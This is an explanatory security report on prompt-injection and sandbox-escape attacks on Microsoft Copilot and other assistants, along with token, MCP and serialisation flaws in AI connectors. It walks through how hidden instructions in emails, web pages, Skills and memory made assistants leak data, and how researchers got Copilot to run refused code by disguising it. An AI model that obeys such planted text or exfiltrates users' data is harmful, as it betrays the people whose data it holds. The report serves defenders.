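The instructions in EchoLeak and SearchLeak were fixed in advance, so the attacker had to guess what would be worth taking and could not react to what came back. ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193) removed that limit. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Rubrik gained a live connection to a victim's Copilot session. They could type a prompt, read Copilot's full answer and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution.

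Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that a single malicious Word file was enough to break out through Copilot's code interpreter into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The attack began when a user asked Copilot about the file. Language models are unreliable at calculation, so when a user wants a chart or an analysis of a spreadsheet, Copilot writes a short Python program and runs it. The program runs in a sandbox, which is supposed to be isolated from the network and from other systems.

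Copilot normally refused to run code that looked like an attempt to inspect the sandbox. Because it judged code by its apparent purpose, the researchers got the same code to run by disguising it as a harmless task. In rare cases, Copilot still refused after unpacking the hidden code without running it. The researchers then gained full control inside the sandbox and escaped to the machine hosting it, which gave them a connection to the outside. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8.

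At the example firm, an attacker with such a channel would not need to know any file names. They could ask which files mention salaries, pick the most promising one and request it a page at a time, all with the victim's permissions. After a single trigger, the attacker could do this without any further action by the victim.

Before ChatMate, Varonis had already published an attack called Reprompt in which the attacker could adapt. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes it as a single-click attack first found in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Lahav explains that Reprompt used Copilot's ordinary internet access to fetch follow-up instructions that depended on earlier replies, and acknowledges that its control loop is closely related to ChatMate's. ChatMate, however, created its own connection by breaking out of the sandbox. A company that removes an assistant's web access would therefore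 block a channel like Reprompt's, but probably not one that starts from the machine outside the sandbox.

An attacker could also keep a channel open through an add-on. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent. A malicious Skill, a package that gives an agent extra instructions for a task, could read commands from an attacker's server and send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. Installing a Skill lets its author put instructions into the agent's context, much as an email lets its sender do so.

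### Instructions that stay in memory

The attacks described so far ended with the session or with the retrieval of a particular email. Some assistants also have a memory, which stores facts and preferences and adds them to the context of later conversations. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a flaw that let an attacker write to the memory of Copilot Personal. The user had to ask Copilot to summarize a web page that contained hidden instructions. Copilot read the hidden text along with the rest of the page and followed an instruction to save something to memory. The user received a normal-looking summary.

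The saved instruction then applied in every later conversation until the user found and deleted it. Changing the password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling the device did not clear the memory. In a demonstration, Varonis had Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless. Varonis says a planted instruction could also make Copilot forward its output to an attacker, but the demonstration did not show this.

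Persistent memory weakens ring-fencing that relies on the assistant handling outside text and private data in separate sessions. If both sessions share a memory, an instruction from a supplier's website can enter that memory in one session and take effect in the other. The firm would need to separate the memories as well.

CoSnitch also included a one-click attack that took data out. An ordinary link could fill in Copilot's prompt box, but the user still had to press Enter. The researchers found an undocumented setting that ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. They found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why this was impossible. Copilot gave a technical explanation with each refusal, and one explanation included the setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

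The prompt could make Copilot search services the user had connected to it, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and Microsoft's OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. To get the data out, the attacker told Copilot to summarise a web page whose address contained the data. Copilot fetched the page as it would any other, so no image had to load and the browser's content security policy did not apply. The attack could continue even if the user closed the tab immediately.

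According to the United Nations University, CoSnitch affected only Copilot Personal, not the Microsoft 365 version that companies buy. It was still a risk to companies whose employees had connected work accounts to the consumer version, where the company's settings for its official assistant might not apply.

### Three new routes for an email

In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three start with an email that Copilot retrieves when an employee asks an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data leave.

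One route (CVE-2026-124115) was again an image relayed by Bing. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. In ReLeak, the browser automatically loaded the image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside address. The relay was first an entry on a published list, then part of a one-click attack, and then part of a zero-click one.

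In another route (CVE-2026-124132), the attacker's instructions made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the user's OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers contacted the address when they processed the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Neither filtering the answer in the chat window nor a stricter browser policy would have helped, because the link was in the file and the request came from a server. An employee watching the screen would have seen nothing at the moment of the leak.

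The remaining route (CVE-2026-78501) went through the code interpreter. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the interpreter's sandboxes, but the researchers got around the isolation and had their code send data directly to an outside server. Code can generally send more data than fits in a web address, so this route may also have allowed larger thefts. The flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, which companies use to build their own agents, offer the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

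Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three attacks, and that Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its results show that attacks using instructions hidden in an email were still possible after Microsoft had spent more than a year improving its defences.

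Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that created test cases, analysed why Copilot had refused and adjusted the next attempt. Such work can establish that an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by sending one untested email.

ReLeak also shows how new features add ways for data to leave a company. Copilot can save documents, which is useful to employees, but other software then processes each saved document, and the developers of that software may never have expected a file to contain stolen data. A review of Copilot's chat window alone would have missed both the file route and the code route.

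### Other vendors' assistants

Leaks through images are older than EchoLeak and have affected most of the large vendors. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on his blog Embrace The Red, he writes that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, and that fixes for Claude, Google's Bard (now Gemini), GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. He considers it one of the most common security flaws in AI applications.

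Zenity Labs, another security research team, likewise wrote that researchers had known EchoLeak's techniques for 12 to 24 months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, nevertheless reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack of its kind. Ravia supports this claim by arguing that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot to a malicious resource or could take only very restricted data. In EchoLeak, the assistant found the malicious resource through its own search. Combining the known techniques let an outsider attack a company whose staff did nothing more than use the product normally.

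Varonis reports a more recent flaw, called RovoBlast, in which one click made Atlassian's AI assistant leak data. Many companies use Atlassian's software to track projects and store internal documentation. The assistant could connect to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, and also to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack. A flaw in Atlassian's product could therefore expose mail that a company keeps with Microsoft.

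Most of the detailed cases here involve Microsoft, but this is weak evidence that its assistant is less secure than others. Copilot is widely used, which attracts researchers, and Microsoft publishes CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services. Its competitors may have similar flaws that fewer people have looked for.

The table sets out the attacks on Microsoft's assistants. "Data reached" means what the published attack could obtain through the victim's account.

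| Attack | Entry | Data reached | Way out | Safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email that Copilot retrieves | Anything already in the context | Image request relayed by Teams | Injection classifier, link and image filter, content security policy |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | One click on a Microsoft link | Mail, calendar and files the victim can search | Image request relayed by Bing | Cleaning of finished answers, content security policy |
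| ChatMate (August 2026) | Document the user asks about | Microsoft 365 data, one prompt at a time | Continuing connection from outside the sandbox | Refusal to run suspicious code, sandbox isolation |
| CoSnitch, data theft (August 2026) | One click on a link to Copilot Personal | Connected mail, files and calendars, chat history, memory | Web page that Copilot fetches | Need for the user to submit the prompt |
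| CoSnitch, memory (August 2026) | Web page the user asks Copilot to summarise | None in the demonstration, which changed later answers | None demonstrated | Separation of page text from instructions |
| ReLeak, image (December 2026) | Email that Copilot retrieves | Confidential data the victim can access | Image request relayed by Bing | Injection defences, limits on outside images |
| ReLeak, file (December 2026) | Email that Copilot retrieves | Confidential data the victim can access | Link in a saved file, contacted by Microsoft's servers | Injection defences |
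| ReLeak, code (December 2026) | Email that Copilot retrieves | Confidential data the victim can access | Direct transfer by executed code | Injection defences, sandbox isolation |

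## Flaws in the software that connects models to data

The attacks on Copilot all depended on the assistant processing text that an attacker had written. Other flaws are in the ordinary software around the model, which stores credentials, passes on requests and keeps customers' data apart. Attackers can exploit them without manipulating the model, so training models to resist prompt injection does little to prevent these attacks.

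### What a connector holds

A connector is software that lets an assistant read from another system, such as a customer database, or act in it. The connector needs a credential for that system, and with cloud services it usually gets one through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator give an application access without telling it a password. The service issues an access token, a string of characters that the application sends with each request. It often also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The user logs in and enters any code from their phone only when granting access. After that, the connector can work for years without another login, and anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it too.

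A token's scopes define what it allows, such as reading contacts but not changing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, explains why it is hard to choose narrow scopes for an agent. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its tasks from users in everyday language, so nobody can list all the permissions it will need beforehand. The easiest option is to grant every permission that might be useful.

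Connectors may also store recent results to avoid fetching them again. If the software files each result under the wording of the request and leaves out the customer's name, a customer who asks for "open tasks" could receive the results stored for another customer who asked the same thing. Arceo and Narsing warn about leaks through stored tool results, and about long conversations that carry data forward without a new permission check at each turn.

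Some agents use a single account of their own for every request. Let $R(u)$ be the set of records that user $u$ may read. To be useful to everyone, the agent's account must be able to read at least

$$A = \bigcup_u R(u)$$

At the example firm, that could be all 100,000 sensitive records. If a warehouse clerk may read 500 of them, the agent can read 99,500 that the clerk may not. The database cannot catch a request for records the user may not read, because every request comes from an account that may read everything. The connector's code has to identify the user and limit the results to $R(u)$, and one mistake there exposes records outside that set. If the connector passes on each user's own token instead, the database checks permissions as it would for any other program.

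### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. In August 2025, thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from hundreds of these Salesforce accounts.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders entered either system, or why the tokens were there. Mandiant's closing summary mentions secrets stolen from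 environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, and the clean-up included replacing secrets found in code. The intruders may have used one of these secrets to enter the cloud environment.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August, they also used Drift's tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

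One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what it contained and how many requests they could make. On 17 August, they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. They got no attachments, but customers had sometimes pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let programs use its services) in the stolen text and replaced them. Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear about the problem until 23 August.

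The thieves did not need to talk to the chatbot. Cloudflare used it to let website visitors contact the company, but the chatbot's account could read the text of every support case. A token that could add new cases but not read old ones would have given the thieves almost nothing, though some of Drift's features may have needed more access.

Restricting where a token works can help even if its scopes stay broad. Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the thieves failed to get into its Salesforce account with a stolen token because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, so other customers had the information to set a similar restriction. It would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's own systems, but these thieves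 used rented servers and the Tor anonymity network.

Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that a technique called Demonstrating Proof of Possession could have prevented the thefts. The application signs each request with a private key, and the service accepts the token only with a valid signature, so a copied token is useless on its own. This would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the intruders could not copy them too.

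Tokens left active after a contract ends are another problem. The thieves also got data from SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, and Trend Micro takes this as a sign that SpyCloud's token was still active.

Similar thefts followed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how attackers compromised Gainsight, another business application, from late October 2025 and used its tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. Klue, which sells information about competitors, noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June 2026, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). The attackers had entered its integration systems and then reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. Poireault (2026) counted at least five security companies among the victims in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*.

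SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three thefts to one criminal group, with up to 700 victims over a year. That is hard to reconcile with Google's figure of more than 700 victims for Drift alone, and Google tracks the Drift thieves under a separate name, UNC6395. No patch to Salesforce would have prevented the thefts, because the attackers used valid tokens in the way the software was designed to allow.

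*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have also been stealing tokens that give access to AI models. They steal them for "LLM-jacking", which means running models on someone else's account.

### Mixed-up customers at Asana

Asana makes software for planning projects and assigning tasks. On 1 May 2025, it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Connecting ten assistants to 20 business systems could take 200 connectors without a common standard, but with MCP it takes 30 pieces of software, one client for each assistant and one server for each system. The server gives the assistant a list of tools with descriptions. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which carries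 it out and returns the result to be added to the model's context.

Asana's server had a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025), quoting Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug had probably been there since the server's release. Asana discovered it on 4 June, almost five weeks after the release, and took the server down. The company said no hacker was involved, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

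The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that Asana put the number of affected customers at about 1,000. This is probably an upper limit, because Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server.

Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error that caused the leak, according to Lyons in The Register. A cache that returned recent results without checking which customer they belonged to would cause this kind of leak, but so would several other mistakes.

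Customers learned of the exposure on 16 June, 12 days after Asana found it. Until then, the public status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the outage as maintenance. Asana asked customers to check what they had received through the server and delete any data that belonged to others. Finding and deleting that data is harder with an assistant than with a web page, because the model may already have included it in a summary or a saved conversation. The data may also have gone to a model provider that had no contract with the data's owner.

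The bug could expose only what a customer's own MCP users could open. A firm where one trainee had tried the connector had much less at risk than one where the managing director had. Narrower credentials would have reduced the exposure, but according to Asana's developer documentation, MCP applications don't require specific scopes, so in practice the limit is whatever the user can see. No choice of scopes would have prevented the mixing of customers' data, which happened on a server that all the customers shared. To prevent that, the database behind the server has to check on every request that the token and the data belong to the same organisation.

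Broad credentials in a connector also make prompt injection more damaging. AuthZed describes a flaw that Invariant Labs found in the use of GitHub's MCP server. A malicious message in a public project could lead an assistant to copy private code and salary information into a public page. A single token gave the assistant access to both the private and the public projects. If the token had covered only the public project, the assistant would have had no private data to copy.

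### Model output treated as trusted data in LangChain

LangChain is a framework, a collection of ready-made code for building agents. In December 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-68664) in the way it saves and reloads data. To save a conversation, for instance, a program converts the objects in its memory to text, a process called serialisation, and later converts the text back into objects.

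LangChain marks its own objects in the saved text with a reserved key, "lc". If a user's data contains the same key, LangChain must escape the data, which means altering it so that it reloads as plain data. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in an open database of flaws, explains that LangChain's saving functions failed to do this, so the program treated the user's data as one of LangChain's own objects when it reloaded the text.

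Safety's *PyPI* (2025) describes a type of object that stands for a secret, such as a password. Developers can use it to save an agent's settings without writing the password into the file, because the program fills in the real value when it loads the settings. An attacker who got a forged object of this type into the saved data could therefore make the program fetch a password. Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* states that the attacker could obtain environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

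The forged object could come from any data that the program saves, including, according to Positive Technologies, the model's own response. A hidden instruction in a document could lead the model to include the reserved key in its answer, which the program would then save and reload. Developers may check what users type but trust the model's output because it comes from their own system.

The severity score is 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further and states that remote attackers could run any code they liked. The detailed ratings behind the score support theft of secrets better than they support that claim, because they put the effect on confidentiality at high, but on data integrity at low and on availability at none. An attacker who can run any code can usually alter data and stop the program as well.

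Suppose the example firm had built its assistant with LangChain and kept the customer database's password in an environment variable. An attacker who obtained the password and could reach the database over the network could query it directly, leaving no trace in the assistant's logs. A password that opened only one table and expired after an hour would have been far less useful to the attacker. The firm could also keep the password in a separate program that runs approved queries for the agent, so that the agent's own program never holds it.

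LangChain fixed the flaw by escaping the key in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Unlike a flaw in a hosted assistant such as Copilot, this one remained in each company's software until the company installed the update.

### Impersonation by email address at ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow to handle requests to their IT and HR departments. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that a stranger who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee in ServiceNow. AppOmni calls the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

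ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from other programs, such as Slack. Each program identifies itself with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the sender to their ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow opened this route to AI agents, it gave every customer's system the same secret, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer's chatbot where the feature was active. To link a sender to an account, ServiceNow required only an email address, with no password or second check.

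An impostor could do little with the chatbot alone, because it matches each message to a "topic", a workflow with steps that a developer has fixed in advance. Costello found that an attacker could send support staff a false request in a colleague's name, but would not see the reply. However, an attacker could also call an internal topic that starts AI agents, including agents that the company had never made available in any chat. ServiceNow supplied all customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello used this agent to create an account and give it administrator rights.

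The agent asked for approval before each step, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor. Costello could send the approval without seeing the question. A confirmation step protects against an agent's mistakes, and sometimes against hidden instructions, but not against someone who is impersonating the user.

As an administrator, the attacker could have reached almost everything a company kept in ServiceNow, such as health information and financial records. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems on 30 October. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), was published on 12 January and gives a severity score of 9.3. CISA's entry in that record lists no exploitation, and ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix.

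MITRE's record lists the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the example agent well. If that agent could only have created support tickets, the impostor could have created false tickets but not administrators. ServiceNow removed the agent and replaced the shared secret. AppOmni points out that customers can still build equally powerful agents, and recommends a second login check whenever the software links an outside user to an account. That check would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage, whatever the agents could do.

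BodySnatcher also shows a limit of the usual remedy for agents that can reach too much, which is to give them only the asker's permissions. ServiceNow applied the permissions of the employee who seemed to be asking, so an impostor could pose as an employee who was allowed to do everything.

### Which of these flaws are new

None of the faults in these four cases is new. Thieves stole access tokens, services showed customers each other's data, and programs loaded forged objects long before language model integrations existed. Sharing one secret among all customers is an even older mistake. Engineers know how to fix each of these faults, which makes them much easier to deal with than prompt injection. For example, escaping a reserved key solves LangChain's problem, just as parameterised queries solve SQL injection.

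*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that established security principles could have prevented many attacks on agents, including some that involve prompt injection. All 11 real attacks it analyses broke the rule that sensitive information must not flow to untrusted places, and at least six broke the rule of least privilege, under which each component gets only the permissions its task requires. However, enforcing these rules in advance is much harder than identifying which one was broken afterwards, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn a request in everyday language into an exact set of permissions.

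The route from a document to the program's internal data exists only because a model is present. In LangChain, the model could turn a sentence in a document into a forged object, whereas a conventional program would have stored the sentence as text.

ServiceNow's impersonation flaw was minor while the chatbot could only follow fixed workflows, but it became critical once the same entry point gave access to agents that could plan their own steps. A company that adds an agent to an existing system therefore has to reassess weaknesses it previously had good reason to tolerate.

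## Why patching is not enough, and the case for isolating data

A company that runs LangChain on its own machines has to install each fix itself. The vendor of a hosted assistant such as Copilot fixes flaws on its own servers, often before customers know about them. Each fix protects every customer at once, including those who would have put off an update. But customers cannot inspect or patch the service, so they depend entirely on how fast the vendor works.

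### From report to fix

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further problems turned up in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that the process took five months, which is very long for such a flaw. He said this was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Customers heard about the flaw on 11 June, by which time they did not need to take any action.

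Novelty doesn't explain the later delays. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches in August 2026. Reprompt, the earlier flaw in the same consumer assistant, stayed open from the end of August 2025 until January 2026, according to BeyondMachines. Other vendors can be slow too. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page extract users' chats from Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant. The researchers gave warning in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August.

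| Flaw | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Time open after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| BodySnatcher (ServiceNow) | 23 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 days |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
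| Grok | June 2026 | Still open in August 2026 | More than a month |

ServiceNow's flaw was an ordinary software fault, which its engineers could fix by replacing a shared secret and removing an agent. In the other four cases, a model followed instructions that its user had not written, which is harder to fix. However, five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the vendors may have given the flaws different priorities.

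An assistant with several flaws stays vulnerable until the vendor fixes the last one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft closed the three ReLeak routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. All three attacks began with the same kind of email. For almost eight weeks after the first fix, an attacker who knew either of the other routes could still have used it.

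Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, so that criminals can't copy the attack. This is sensible, but it leaves customers with no reason to take their own precautions in the months before the fix.

### What a patch leaves in place

EchoLeak had to get past several safeguards in turn, so Microsoft could stop the published attack by blocking a single step. But an attacker only has to find a substitute for the blocked step and can reuse the rest. ReLeak, for example, used a Bing relay in place of EchoLeak's Teams relay.

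The patches closed specific attack routes, but the model still received a stranger's email and the company's documents as one text. Gruss called this the basic design flaw. He expected a lasting fix to require either extra controls around each agent or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

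SQL injection shows how long even a fixable flaw can last. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of data leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time with no complete fix available.

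### Demonstrations and thefts

There is still little public evidence that criminals have stolen company data through prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36 prominent cases from February 2023 to January 2026, nearly all of them demonstrations by researchers. The clearest financial loss came in November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but this was a public game in which players paid to try to persuade the agent to release its prize money.

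The demonstrations have become more elaborate. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages: getting text into the context, overcoming the model's refusals, exploring the system, persisting in memory or stored documents, receiving new orders from the attacker, spreading to other systems, and doing the intended harm. None of the three cases from 2023 involved four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. These counts measure what skilled researchers can build, which may be well ahead of what criminals do.

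Google looked for real attacks by searching the public web for known injection patterns. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search drew on 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. A small number of the injections were designed to make an AI system send out data. One targeted a computer's password file and a folder that normally contains access keys. But the researchers found few advanced attacks, and concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", as quoted in *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026).

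That search could not have found an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives in a private mailbox. Searching for known patterns is also more likely to catch crude attacks than instructions that read like ordinary office prose.

Evidence of criminal interest has grown since then. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the email security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. These emails show that attackers have tried the method, but not whether it worked on any assistant.

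Criminals use the technique, and so has at least one company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company sent AI agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and data from the machines they ran on. Alibaba Cloud called the prompts an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop using them.

News reports can make demonstrations look like thefts. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The hackers were researchers at Cato, which knows of no real attack that used these flaws.

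Microsoft also says that neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak affected any customers. Such statements are useful evidence because a vendor can search its logs for traces of an attack once it knows what to look for, but they are less reliable when an attack resembles normal use. In CoSnitch, the data left in an ordinary web request, and Varonis says that the change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security software would flag. Theft by prompt injection has probably been rare so far, but the true number of cases could be well above the number detected.

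The thefts that are known to have happened on a large scale, such as the one through Drift's tokens, did not involve prompt injection.

### Hundreds of new flaws a month

AI has made it much faster to find flaws in ordinary code. In 2026, Anthropic gave Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that its engineers could search Microsoft's products before attackers had similar tools. According to details ProPublica obtained of an internal meeting in mid-May, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in April alone in SharePoint, which stores many of the files that Copilot searches. Microsoft had found hundreds more across products that included Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot itself, and had not yet patched most of them.

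One manager at the meeting called the work "a mad dash". The engineers were treating 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up, although Microsoft later played down the date's importance. The company released more than 200 patches in June, which experts said was a record, and more than 600 on 14 July.

Microsoft repairs the most dangerous flaws first. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical ones, then the important ones in August, and then start on about 300 of moderate severity. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, warns that Microsoft may underestimate the danger by working in this order, because four minor flaws can combine into a serious one. EchoLeak combined flaws in this way. Microsoft says it has long taken such combinations into account.

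For ordinary flaws, faster searching may eventually favour defenders. Vendors have the full source code and sometimes get new models first, and a flaw they repair properly is gone. The danger is greatest while the backlog lasts, especially since attackers already have parts of Microsoft's source code. Defenders have less hope of stopping prompt injection, because attackers can always reword an instruction. Cato's use of AI agents in the ReLeak research suggests that automated searching also makes attacks easier to develop.

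### Limiting the loss from an unknown flaw

A company can't know how many undiscovered flaws its assistant has, but it can find out how many records the assistant can reach. If *N* is the number of successful attacks and *R* the average number of records that each one exposes, the expected loss is

$$L = N \times R$$

Patches and better-trained models reduce *N*. Isolating data reduces *R*, and it does so without anyone having to know how the attack works.

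Suppose that, without a fence, each successful attack on the example firm exposes all 100,000 sensitive records. The firm then builds a fence that leaves 5,000 records within reach. The fence itself has flaws, and in 5 percent of successful attacks it fails completely. The average exposure is

$$R = 0.95 \times 5{,}000 + 0.05 \times 100{,}000 = 9{,}750$$

This is about a tenfold reduction, whether the firm suffers one successful attack or twenty. It also combines with other defences, so if a better model halves the number of successful attacks, the expected loss falls about 20-fold in total.

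The figures are invented, so we should check how much depends on them. The table shows the average number of records exposed per successful attack.

| Records left within reach | Fence never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 20% of the time | Fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,950 | 20,800 | 50,500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,750 | 24,000 | 52,500 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |

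If a fence fails 20 percent of the time, cutting the reachable records from 5,000 to 1,000 hardly reduces the expected loss, because most of that loss comes from the failures. The firm would do better to make the fence more reliable. Once the fence is reliable, the number of records left within reach matters much more.

The calculation counts exposed records, but an attacker may take far fewer. EchoLeak could send out only as much data as fits in a web address. If an attacker steals one record per attack, the fence doesn't reduce the number stolen, though the stolen record may be a delivery date instead of a salary. The tenfold reduction applies best to attackers who can export everything they reach, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens, or who have a continuing channel like ChatMate's.

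Records also differ in value. Fencing off 95,000 old delivery notes achieves very little if 5,000 bank details remain within reach. The firm could weight each record by the damage its loss would cause, then apply the same formula to the total weight.

### When the fence has flaws of its own

The controls that ring-fence data are also software, and researchers have bypassed several. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Atlassian's assistant that bypassed an organisation-wide restriction on web searches. The attackers' logs contained project tickets and internal documents. Brodt and colleagues report that attackers could have extracted customer data from Salesforce's Agentforce by paying $5 for an expired domain that was still on the list of trusted addresses.

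These failures don't defeat the argument for isolation, because the calculation already includes a chance that the fence fails. But they make that chance harder to estimate. The calculation needs the fence's failure rate *when an attack has already succeeded*, which can be much higher than its general failure rate. An attacker skilled enough to take over an assistant may also be able to break its fence. If the fence depends on the model obeying an instruction never to open personnel files, whoever controls the model has probably defeated the fence already. At a failure rate of 50 percent, the example firm's exposure is 52,500 records, so isolation reduces it by less than half.

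The fence should therefore depend as little as possible on anything the attacker might control. A personnel database with no connection to the assistant stays out of reach even if the attacker gains complete control of the model. A filter that runs in the same program as the model offers less assurance.

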